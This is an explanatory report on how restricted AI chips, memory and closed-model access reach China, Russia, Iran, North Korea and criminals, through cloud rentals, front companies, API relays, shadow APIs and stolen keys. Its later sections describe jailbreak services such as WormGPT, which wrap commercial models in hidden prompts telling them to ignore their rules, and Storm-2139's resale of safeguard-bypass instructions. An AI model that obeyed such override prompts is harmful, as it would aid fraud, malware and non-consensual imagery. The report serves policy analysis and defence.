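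Resale is a harder problem because if one cloud company rents chips to a second, which rents them to a third, only the last may know who is using them. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, and the word "for" seems intended to cover these chains. Each company will probably ask its own customer for a written promise, which has the same weakness as an end-user certificate.

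In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs by foreigners. The rule would have covered American providers and their foreign resellers, but not an independent cloud company in Malaysia. BIS also requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their customers, to keep unauthorised users from reaching those chips remotely.

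### First reactions

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule showed that America was serious about "closing dangerous export control loopholes", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Shortly before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

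Others were less sure that the rule would work. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questioned the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and BIS's capacity to enforce it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is sensible legal advice, but it suggests that some operators will redesign their networks around the threshold.

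The clearest sign that the rule could hurt Chinese developers is a report about Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to offshore chips. It may keep some access through licences, small rentals or rentals that conceal the tenant. Still, if the sources are right, one of China's best developers depends on offshore chips for much of its speed.

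### Would it be better to leave access open?

The argument for allowing remote access is that a rented chip stays under the provider's control. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) makes this argument and proposes identity checks for cloud customers. It points out that a government can regulate how much computing power a customer gets and suspend it at any time, which it cannot do with a chip that has been sold. A smuggled H100 in Shenzhen may work for years without any American knowing where it is. If a Chinese company instead rents an H100 in Kuala Lumpur, the chip's location is known, and its owner has a reason to follow American rules because it wants to buy more chips from Nvidia.

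Banning Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad could also increase smuggling. A developer that loses its Malaysian servers still wants the computing power, and seems likely to replace some of it by paying smugglers more or buying more from Huawei. Chip supply limits how much either source can replace, and smuggling 36,000 B200s is much harder than renting them.

However, the owner's ability to see who rents its chips is mostly of theoretical use to the US government. Before November 2026, the owner generally had no duty to report its customers, and in the hard-drive case it reportedly helped the Chinese customer appear Malaysian. Disconnecting customers also works much better against some uses than others. A Chinese company that runs its chatbot on rented chips loses the service when the owner disconnects it. But if the company has spent three months training a model, it has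 already copied the weights to China, and disconnecting it only prevents the next model.

That makes the case for open access fairly weak for large training runs and stronger for running finished models. The new rule treats the two alike above the threshold, but BIS could distinguish between them when it grants licences. For example, it could allow a service to run on condition that the landlord reports who is using it and for what.

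## How do Huawei, Russia, Iran and North Korea obtain restricted chips?

Huawei, Russia, Iran and North Korea face much wider bans than ordinary Chinese companies such as ByteDance. Huawei's Entity List restrictions cover even slow chips, and Russia has faced roughly the same restrictions since February 2022. Iran and North Korea are under near-total embargoes.

Huawei designs its own AI processors, the Ascend series, so unlike the three states, it mainly needs a factory to make them and a supplier of fast memory.

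### How TSMC came to make Huawei's processors

Until September 2020, Huawei could use TSMC, the world's best chipmaker. TSMC made the first Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in 2019. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, calls it the most powerful AI chip of its time on paper. After US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company redesigned the chip for SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Many observers thought the resulting Ascend 910B was entirely Chinese.

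In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see how they are made, opened a 910B and found a die made by TSMC. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip can contain several. Taipei Times (2024) reports that TechInsights told TSMC about the finding before publishing it, and that TSMC notified the US Commerce Department.

Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a chip from TSMC closely resembling the old Ascend 910, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any link to Huawei. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since then. TSMC's statement could be true of direct sales even if Huawei ended up with the dies. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, which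 is an administrative decision, not a criminal conviction.

Estimates of the quantity grew quickly. In October 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described thousands of wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into dies, and still attributed most 910Bs to SMIC. Government officials later told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the total was more than 2 million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. In April 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put it at 2.9 million, and Lennart Heim's estimate is about the same.

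The 910B uses one of these dies and its successor, the 910C, uses two, so 2.9 million would be enough for 800,000 of the former and 1.05 million of the latter. Sophgo paid about $500 million for the wafers, or roughly $170 a die. A 910C has about 0.8 times the processing power of an H100, so each die contributes about 0.4:

2,900,000 dies × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 million H100e

Even the lower figure of 2 million dies gives 800,000 H100e, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The comparison overstates Huawei's usable computing power, because its software gets less out of each chip and a die can't be used until it is packaged with memory. Still, one customer's orders at one factory may have given China more computing power than all the smuggling. Epoch AI's total for legal imports and Chinese-made chips presumably includes many of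 these processors, so some of the chips it counts as Chinese-made were not made entirely in China.

McGuire says that the number of Ascend dies SMIC made in the same period is unknown. Patel and colleagues say that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies. If SMIC made few, the enforcement failure was worse than people thought, but China was also less able to make these chips itself than they thought.

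### What a chip factory can see

A contract factory, or foundry, makes chips that other companies have designed. The customer sends files that describe, layer by layer, the shapes that form the chip's billions of transistors. These files do not have to identify who drew the design or who will buy the chip. A resemblance to another company's chip is only weak evidence of who designed it, because designers often license the same standard blocks.

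The foundry may not know the final chip's speed, because that depends partly on how fast the customer runs the chip and how many dies go into one package, which another company may assemble. Before 2025, a front company could "simply lie" about the specifications and the end user, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) to BIS.

TSMC did have some clues. The 910B die measures 665 square millimetres, six times the area of the processor in a Huawei phone of the same period, and few products other than server and AI chips need one so large. TSMC had also made the earlier Ascend, so it could have compared the two designs. But Sophgo sold AI processors of its own, so a large die from it was less surprising. Foundries also promise to keep customers' designs secret, so they would have to be careful about comparing one customer's files with another's.

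### What the United States and Taiwan did

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same space.

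The possible $1 billion fine on TSMC would be about twice the value of the wafers. The largest comparable case that Claims Journal mentions is BIS's $300 million penalty on Seagate in 2023 for sending $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei. In August 2026 the House committee still called the TSMC fine "potential", though some accounts treat it as settled.

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply them. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that Taiwan also plans five-year prison terms for illicit exports of AI servers to China. That measure targets the trade in finished servers and would not by itself expose a front company ordering chips from a foundry.

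The most direct response to the Sophgo case was BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule. It requires factories to presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a restricted AI chip. Factories can rebut this presumption in several ways. For example, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a designer approved or authorised by BIS can certify that the chip is slow enough, or the company that packages it outside China can attest that the chip has fewer than a set number of transistors, initially 30 billion.

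Transistor count is a useful measure because a factory can estimate it without trusting the customer. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on a 7-nanometre process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, Huawei's 665-square-millimetre die would have about 44 billion, well over the limit.

The foundry rule had a legal weakness, though. It set out how factories should classify a chip, but the worldwide licence requirement for chips in that class came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that BIS had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective, at least for front companies in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The Republican chairman of the House committee warned of the same ambiguity three weeks later, but added that, as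 far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of its chip rules. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also gave factories fewer ways to clear chips from unapproved designers. Factories can no longer infer a chip's performance from the customer's specifications, so the check doesn't rely on the customer's honesty, but it also delays many honest customers. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers in response, and the new rule threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026).

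Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, believe that Huawei also used shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and a 5-nanometre server processor. They give less public evidence for this than TechInsights found inside the 910B. Neither product is an AI chip, but if the claim is right, the orders would free SMIC's factories to make more Ascends.

### Memory for Huawei

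An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor and deliver data fast enough that it doesn't have to wait. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, while Chinese production is only beginning to grow.

BIS announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of the 11.4 million it supplied directly. China got about 13 million stacks from all suppliers and routes, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Buyers had months of warning because the press and officials had already discussed the controls.

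Selling HBM to a Chinese company before the deadline could be legal, but knowingly supplying Huawei without a licence was not. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* (Particle News) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. Both accounts could be right. The physical evidence is fairly strong, since TechInsights found Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC parts in the 910C (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

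Some HBM allegedly kept reaching China after the deadline because the rule covered separate HBM stacks but not HBM inside a finished chip that was slow enough to export. According to Patel and colleagues, intermediaries attached Samsung memory to a cheap processor and shipped the package to China legally, and the buyer then removed the memory. The analysts based this partly on a sudden rise in a distributor's revenue. That revenue had returned to normal by September 2025, and they thought the trade had stopped, though they did not rule out other smuggling.

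In the same article they forecast that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million for the year, partly because Huawei designed a new chip, the 950PR, that appears to use slower memory which China can make in quantity:

| Ascend chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
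| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. That third supplies more than two-fifths of the computing power, because a 910C is faster than either version of the 950. The split is a median estimate from a model and could be far off for any one row.

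Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei can use Chinese HBM, smuggle in more foreign HBM, or accept slower memory. Smuggling would help a lot, but Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as China's entire domestic supply, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

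### Russia

The best-documented diversion of AI servers to Russia went through a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that trade records showed the company exporting 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Servers of this type hold eight Nvidia or AMD AI chips each, so the shipments could have contained almost 8,900. Bloomberg traced the supply back to Malaysia.

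The US Treasury sanctioned the exporter at the end of that month. India's foreign ministry replied that, as it understood the matter, the Indian companies on the Treasury's list had not broken Indian law. A sale that the US prohibits may be legal where it happens, as in the Chinese resale market. Trade records show only what the exporter declared, not where the servers are running or who uses them.

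The servers' declared price of $270,000 each is about the same as in the Earthmade case, so it shows no obvious sanctions premium. Russian traders may still have added one before the machines reached their users.

Most of the evidence about Russia concerns parts that are much cheaper than AI chips. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) cites a Ukrainian government analysis that found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them of US origin. The components include microcontrollers and other ordinary chips that are also used in cars and washing machines. AI processors are harder to hide in this kind of trade because an AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and relatively few companies need one.

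In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a Russian attack drone called the V2U. The Jetson is a small computer for running AI models on robots and cameras, and some versions cost a few hundred dollars. A drone can use it to recognise a target without a radio link, though it cannot train a large model. Traders can buy Jetsons in small numbers almost anywhere, so export controls designed around eight-chip servers are unlikely to stop these purchases.

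The middlemen are numerous and easy to replace. The New York Times reported in 2024 that nearly $4 billion worth of restricted chips had entered Russia since it invaded Ukraine, from more than 6,000 companies, many of them in Hong Kong. The average company supplied less than $700,000 worth. WireScreen described a chip pipeline from Malaysia through Hong Kong to Russia in November 2026, so the Hong Kong route appears to still be in use.

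Goods also reach Russia through Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the Maldives, according to David Rybicki, a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed. He expects BIS to place agents in some of these countries. Bloomberg reported that Kazakhstan's exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia rose from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022. Such a large rise just after the invasion strongly suggests transshipment, but $3.7 million would have bought only about 14 of the Indian company's servers.

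Sanctions appear to raise Russia's costs. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters' prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian customers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for customers elsewhere. The study covers many kinds of goods, not only chips, and Russians buying better versions of the same product could account for part of the rise. Even so, a gap that wide is hard to explain without a large premium for risk and the lack of other sellers.

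Ukrainian victims of Russian air strikes have sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser in Texas, alleging that the companies allowed components to reach Russian weapons makers. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they did not make the sales themselves, and Mouser denies the allegations. The motion was still pending in May 2026.

### Iran and North Korea

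Iran was buying American computer parts through intermediaries long before export controls on AI chips existed. In 2006, Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting motherboards to Iran through a buyer in Dubai and paid a $150,000 fine. That case is not evidence of what AI hardware Iran has today or how it gets it.

Iran's own announcements are more informative, though its government has reason to exaggerate. In 2021 it unveiled a supercomputer called Simorgh with a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops, or 560 trillion operations a second. If that refers to 64-bit arithmetic, as is usual for supercomputers, one server with eight H100s has about the same peak speed. Such a modest speed for a national flagship suggests that Iran had trouble getting advanced chips in quantity, at least in 2021. It could have bought more since then, and it could install 200 servers in a commercial data centre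 without announcing them.

A UN resolution of December 2017 forbids member states to supply North Korea with machinery and electrical equipment, including computers, so even an ordinary laptop is contraband. A UN panel of experts investigated breaches until April 2024, when it closed because Russia had vetoed its renewal. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, then set up their own monitoring team. Its first two reports, in 2025, dealt with North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and with its cybercrime and overseas IT workers. Neither surveyed the country's computing power.

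Hyuk Kim's 2024 study for 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, used scientific papers to trace the country's AI research, including work on war-game simulation. Such papers are better evidence of what North Koreans study than of what machines they own. In November 2025 South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy reported that a North Korean institute had used an Nvidia "GeForce RTX 2700" for AI research. Nvidia has never sold a card with that number, so it may be a mistake for the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018 that cost about $500. One RTX 2070 is enough to experiment with speech or face recognition, and a traveller could carry it in hand luggage.

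This fragmentary evidence doesn't show how many AI chips either country has. The evidence for North Korea is a single card whose name is probably wrong.

### How the four compare

| Buyer | Largest documented supply of AI hardware | Price | Middlemen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 2–3 million TSMC dies; about 13 million memory stacks | About $170 a die | One main company for dies, several for memory |
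| Russia | 1,111 AI servers in five months | About $270,000 a server; large premiums on other controlled goods | Thousands of small traders, a few large exporters |
| Iran | No reliable count; a modest supercomputer in 2021 | Unknown | Dubai intermediary in an older case |
| North Korea | No reliable count; one reported gaming card | Unknown | Unknown |

If all 8,900 chips in the Indian shipments were H100s, they would amount to about 9,000 H100e, less than 1% of what Huawei's TSMC dies could provide. Huawei also appears to have paid close to the normal factory rate, because TSMC thought it was serving an ordinary customer, while Russian buyers often deal with traders who know the sales are restricted and can charge more.

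Huawei's supply was easier to cut off than Russia's. Very few factories could make its processor, and once TSMC had identified the customer, it could stop shipments in a day. Huawei could keep building chips for two years only because it had stockpiled the dies. When the Treasury sanctions one of Russia's suppliers, thousands of others can still sell microcontrollers. Setting up a new trading company in Hong Kong also costs far less than setting up a chip designer that TSMC will accept as a customer.

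## How do barred users and criminals buy access to closed AI models?

To use a closed model, someone in Moscow or Shanghai only needs an account that the model's owner believes belongs to somebody else. Sellers of access therefore deal in accounts, passwords and other people's identities, and don't have to move hardware across several borders, as Russia's suppliers did with 1,111 heavy servers. Many of their customers are programmers who want a better or cheaper coding tool, but criminals use some of the same channels.

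### Whom the companies refuse to serve

Customers in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's API directly, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre. Dawn reports in *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) that Anthropic does not serve companies based in those three countries or in North Korea. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists Google's Gemini among models restricted or unavailable in mainland China.

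The bans on users in China are AI companies' own policy, while sanctions would restrict service to Iran and North Korea even without such policies. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, mistakenly attributes the Chinese bans to the US government.

Anthropic introduced its September 2025 rule against majority-owned subsidiaries in response to Chinese companies that had kept paying openly for access by incorporating elsewhere. Anthropic justified the rule in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) by saying that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. An executive put the cost to Anthropic's revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

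Many Chinese programmers still want Claude, Anthropic's model. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers said they preferred it to Chinese models for writing code and were eager to try each new version.

### Accounts, subscriptions and relays

A user in China can connect through a VPN and register with a foreign phone number and bank card, or buy a ready-made account from an online shop. Several people can also share one subscription. These methods are awkward for a company with fifty programmers, and the provider may close the account at any time.

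Barred users and criminals can buy access through an API relay, whose operator collects many accounts and gives each customer a separate key. The customer's software sends requests to the relay, which forwards them through one of its own accounts and returns the answers. The provider sees the relay's location and account but not the customer's. If the provider closes one account, the relay switches to another, and the customer may not notice.

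In China, people call these relays "transfer stations". Customers usually pay through Alipay or WeChat, and Chainalysis found that 40 of the 100 services it surveyed also took cryptocurrency.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives the most detailed account of the trade. Account merchants register accounts in bulk, other firms supply phone numbers that can receive verification codes, and relay operators buy from both. Small resellers buy from the relays and sell to individuals. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when an AI provider shuts down a relay, the merchants and customers are still there for the next one.

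Larger resellers have begun to use shell companies, as chip smugglers do. They set them up in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting. The smugglers in the Houston case also used a front company, but the resellers don't have to move goods through a warehouse.

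Reselling access breaches the providers' terms. Relays also generally break Chinese rules, which require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian says small relays get away with ignoring the rules, but the risk grows as the business does.

### How relays sell below the official price

Access through a relay usually costs much less than the official price, whereas smuggled chips cost more than legal ones. Qian says a common rate is one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the word fragments that AI companies count to measure use. A yuan is worth about 14 cents, so the customer saves about 86%.

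Some offers are cheaper still. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. That comes to 1.8 cents per dollar of credit. (Lenhard gives the rate as $0.13, which appears to be a figure in yuan.)

Part of the discount comes from splitting subscriptions among customers. Anthropic sells a $200 monthly plan that allows far more use than $200 would buy through the API. A relay that charges 14 cents on the dollar recovers the $200 once its customers use about $1,400 worth of tokens at API prices. At 1.8 cents, they would have to use about $11,000 worth in a month, so the cheapest relays probably have other sources of access too.

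According to Qian, relay operators register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 of free credit, buy other people's unused quotas, and exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. Some accounts come from stolen or fraudulent bank cards, though nobody knows how many. Operators can also save money by sending customers' requests to a cheaper model, or earn more by selling records of customers' conversations, which a developer could use to train a rival model. Chinese developers say that such sales happen, but Qian could not verify that relays sell records systematically.

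The discounts also force Chinese AI companies to compete with American models sold at a fraction of their price. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.8 cost $7.50 through the most reputable relays, while the same number from the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $4.20 from its own developer. GLM-5.2 was still struggling to compete despite its lower price.

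### How many relays are there?

The best count comes from Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in an eight-day scan, and that the number later grew to more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 hosting networks, none with more than about 11% of them, and all but 58 ran one of two free programs.

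These servers are not necessarily separate businesses, since one operator may run hundreds and a group of friends may run one. Relay software also has honest uses. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, notes that companies typically use such programs to store repeated queries and reduce their own bills.

Team Cymru also found that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days to one cluster of 304 relays in the United States. That is roughly 3.5 gigabytes per address, as much text as several thousand long novels. No one could type that much in eight days, so most of it must have come from software.

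Seventeen relays sent 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and received 1.4 gigabytes back, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru said this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but its researchers could not read the messages. Ordinary use of a coding tool might produce a similar ratio, because such tools typically resend the whole conversation and the relevant files with each request and often get a short answer.

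There is less evidence about the number of sellers. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an office building in Beijing's university district who said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models. IANS repeats a claim that tens of thousands of such businesses exist nationwide, without saying who counted them. Chainalysis found that payments to relays from wallets it suspects are Chinese rise in the days after a new American model comes out, but it cautions that the data cannot confirm why.

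### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

A relay's customer sees only text and cannot directly check which model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues tested this for what they call shadow APIs, services that use their own accounts to resell model access to customers in restricted regions without disclosing its source.

Researchers examined papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose public code called a commercial language model. Of these, 21 used a shadow API. By searching for the same services elsewhere, the researchers identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them, 116 of which had passed peer review. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

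They then bought access to eight models from each of three popular services, which they labelled A, E and H. To identify the model behind each of the 24 connections, they used a fingerprinting program that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. This table shows the closest match for each.

| Model sold | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as sold | Qwen2.5-7B |
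| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as sold |
| GPT-5-mini | as sold | as sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | as sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as sold | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as sold | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 connections, about 46%, failed the check. Three others matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official model's. In tests on connections the researchers had set up themselves, the program was 96% accurate and wrongly failed 3% of the genuine ones. At that rate, checking 24 connections should produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

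Fraud to save money would explain only some of the failures. In six cases the match was a smaller or less capable model. In the most striking one, a customer who paid for GPT-5 seems to have got GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. But two customers apparently got a bigger model than they had ordered, and two got a newer one. Some operators may send requests to whichever account is available. The program can match only models in its reference collection, so the names in the table are less certain than the mismatches themselves.

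Even a model that passed the fingerprint check could perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.82% through Google's own API to about 37% through each service. The three services also agreed with Google's answers at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. They may all buy from the same wholesaler, or run the same software with a setting that cuts the model's reasoning short, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

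Results for other models were much better. On mathematics and science questions, service E averaged only 2.64 percentage points below the official models, so some buyers evidently get roughly what they paid for. The researchers did not test 14 of the services, which could be better or worse.

The substitutions matter even to people who never use a relay, because researchers who do use one publish their results under the official model's name. In one test of whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could be tricked into giving harmful answers, the harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the three services. A safety researcher who used a relay would have reported that Google's model was safer than it is.

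### Stolen keys and the people who pay for them

Some sellers steal other people's accounts instead of paying for their own. A company that builds a product on a closed model has an API key, which works like a password, and any use of the key is billed to the company. Programmers sometimes publish keys by mistake in shared code, and intruders find others in poorly secured cloud accounts. Using stolen access to run language models is called LLMjacking, which Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* describes as hijacking a model by stealing its API keys.

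The victim gets the bill, which can grow very quickly because a program can send requests all day. In May 2024 the cloud-security company Sysdig estimated that, in the worst case, an attacker using a victim's account to its limits could run up more than $46,000 a day. Lenhard, who once worked on software that connects companies to AI models, heard stories of companies losing millions of dollars a day to this and other abuse, but gives no names or details that would let anyone check them.

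Relay operators can also get access without stealing an API key, by routing requests through unprotected customer-support chatbots. A shop can then end up paying for its chatbot to write code for a stranger. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, says the relay market has made him more cautious about putting his own AI applications online, because many people can now profit from finding an unprotected one.

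In the best-known legal case, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, a group it calls Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Microsoft had discovered in late July that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The keys came from public websites.

Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and sold them, and users. According to its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the providers allegedly resold access to Microsoft's AI services with instructions for getting round the safeguards, and users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.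 The complaint also alleges that one of them had a tool built to use what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

These are claims in a civil suit, not criminal charges or findings. The suit's most immediate effect was on the group's infrastructure. TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order and let Microsoft seize a web domain the group used. An American court can take away a domain registered through an American company, even though it has little power over a developer in Iran.

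Professional hackers also use the relay market. According to the security firm SOCRadar, Google's security company Mandiant has named two relay programs as tools of a China-linked hacking group. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, warns that relays mix traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms, which can make malicious activity hard to detect.

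### Criminal chatbots and what is inside them

Since 2023, sellers on underground forums have also advertised chatbots made for crime. The sellers of WormGPT, one of the first, promised help with scams and malware without ChatGPT's refusals. Despite names like this, criminals are mostly not training their own models.

Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University published the first systematic study of the trade at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. They examined 212 malicious services and projects and traced them to eight underlying models. Some services used open-weight models without safeguards. Others passed the customer's question to a commercial API, along with a hidden prompt intended to make the model ignore its rules. The researchers recovered 182 such prompts.

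Only 14 of the 212 were services sold to criminals, so the underground market was smaller than the total suggests. The other 198 were projects on public websites where anyone can set up a chatbot. The study also covers the market in 2023, when models were far weaker than in 2026.

In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold under the WormGPT name. One ran on Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In both cases, the seller had added instructions to ignore the original model's rules.

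An advertisement for a new criminal AI is poor evidence that anyone has built a new model. The product can usually do no more than the model it runs on, and customers pay to avoid refusals without having to find a working prompt themselves. If the seller uses a commercial API, the model's owner can read the requests and close the account, but it can't do either if the seller runs a downloaded model.

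### Getting into a model that is not on sale

AI companies sometimes give their most capable models only to selected organisations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let only a limited number of organisations test its Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

A handful of unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced its plan for the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which cites documents and a person familiar with the matter. They belonged to a private Discord group and had used the model regularly since. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they guessed the model's web address and reached it through an outside contractor's systems. One of them reportedly worked for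 such a contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's services.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group asked Mythos only to do simple things such as making websites and did not try any hacking, though that account seems to come largely from the group's side. Unlike someone who had stolen the weights, the group could use Mythos only as long as Anthropic's servers responded to its requests.

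If the reports are right, the weak point was insiders' access rather than the approved list itself. Employees of the approved organisations and contractors for the model's developer have logins and knowledge of internal systems that can let in people nobody approved. Chip sellers have the same problem with their customers' customers, but Anthropic could at least cut off the intruders once it knew about them.

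### Identity checks and their costs

Providers began by blocking connections from barred countries and requiring a foreign phone number, bank card and matching billing address at registration. In April 2026 Anthropic started asking some users, such as those whose accounts look suspicious, for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

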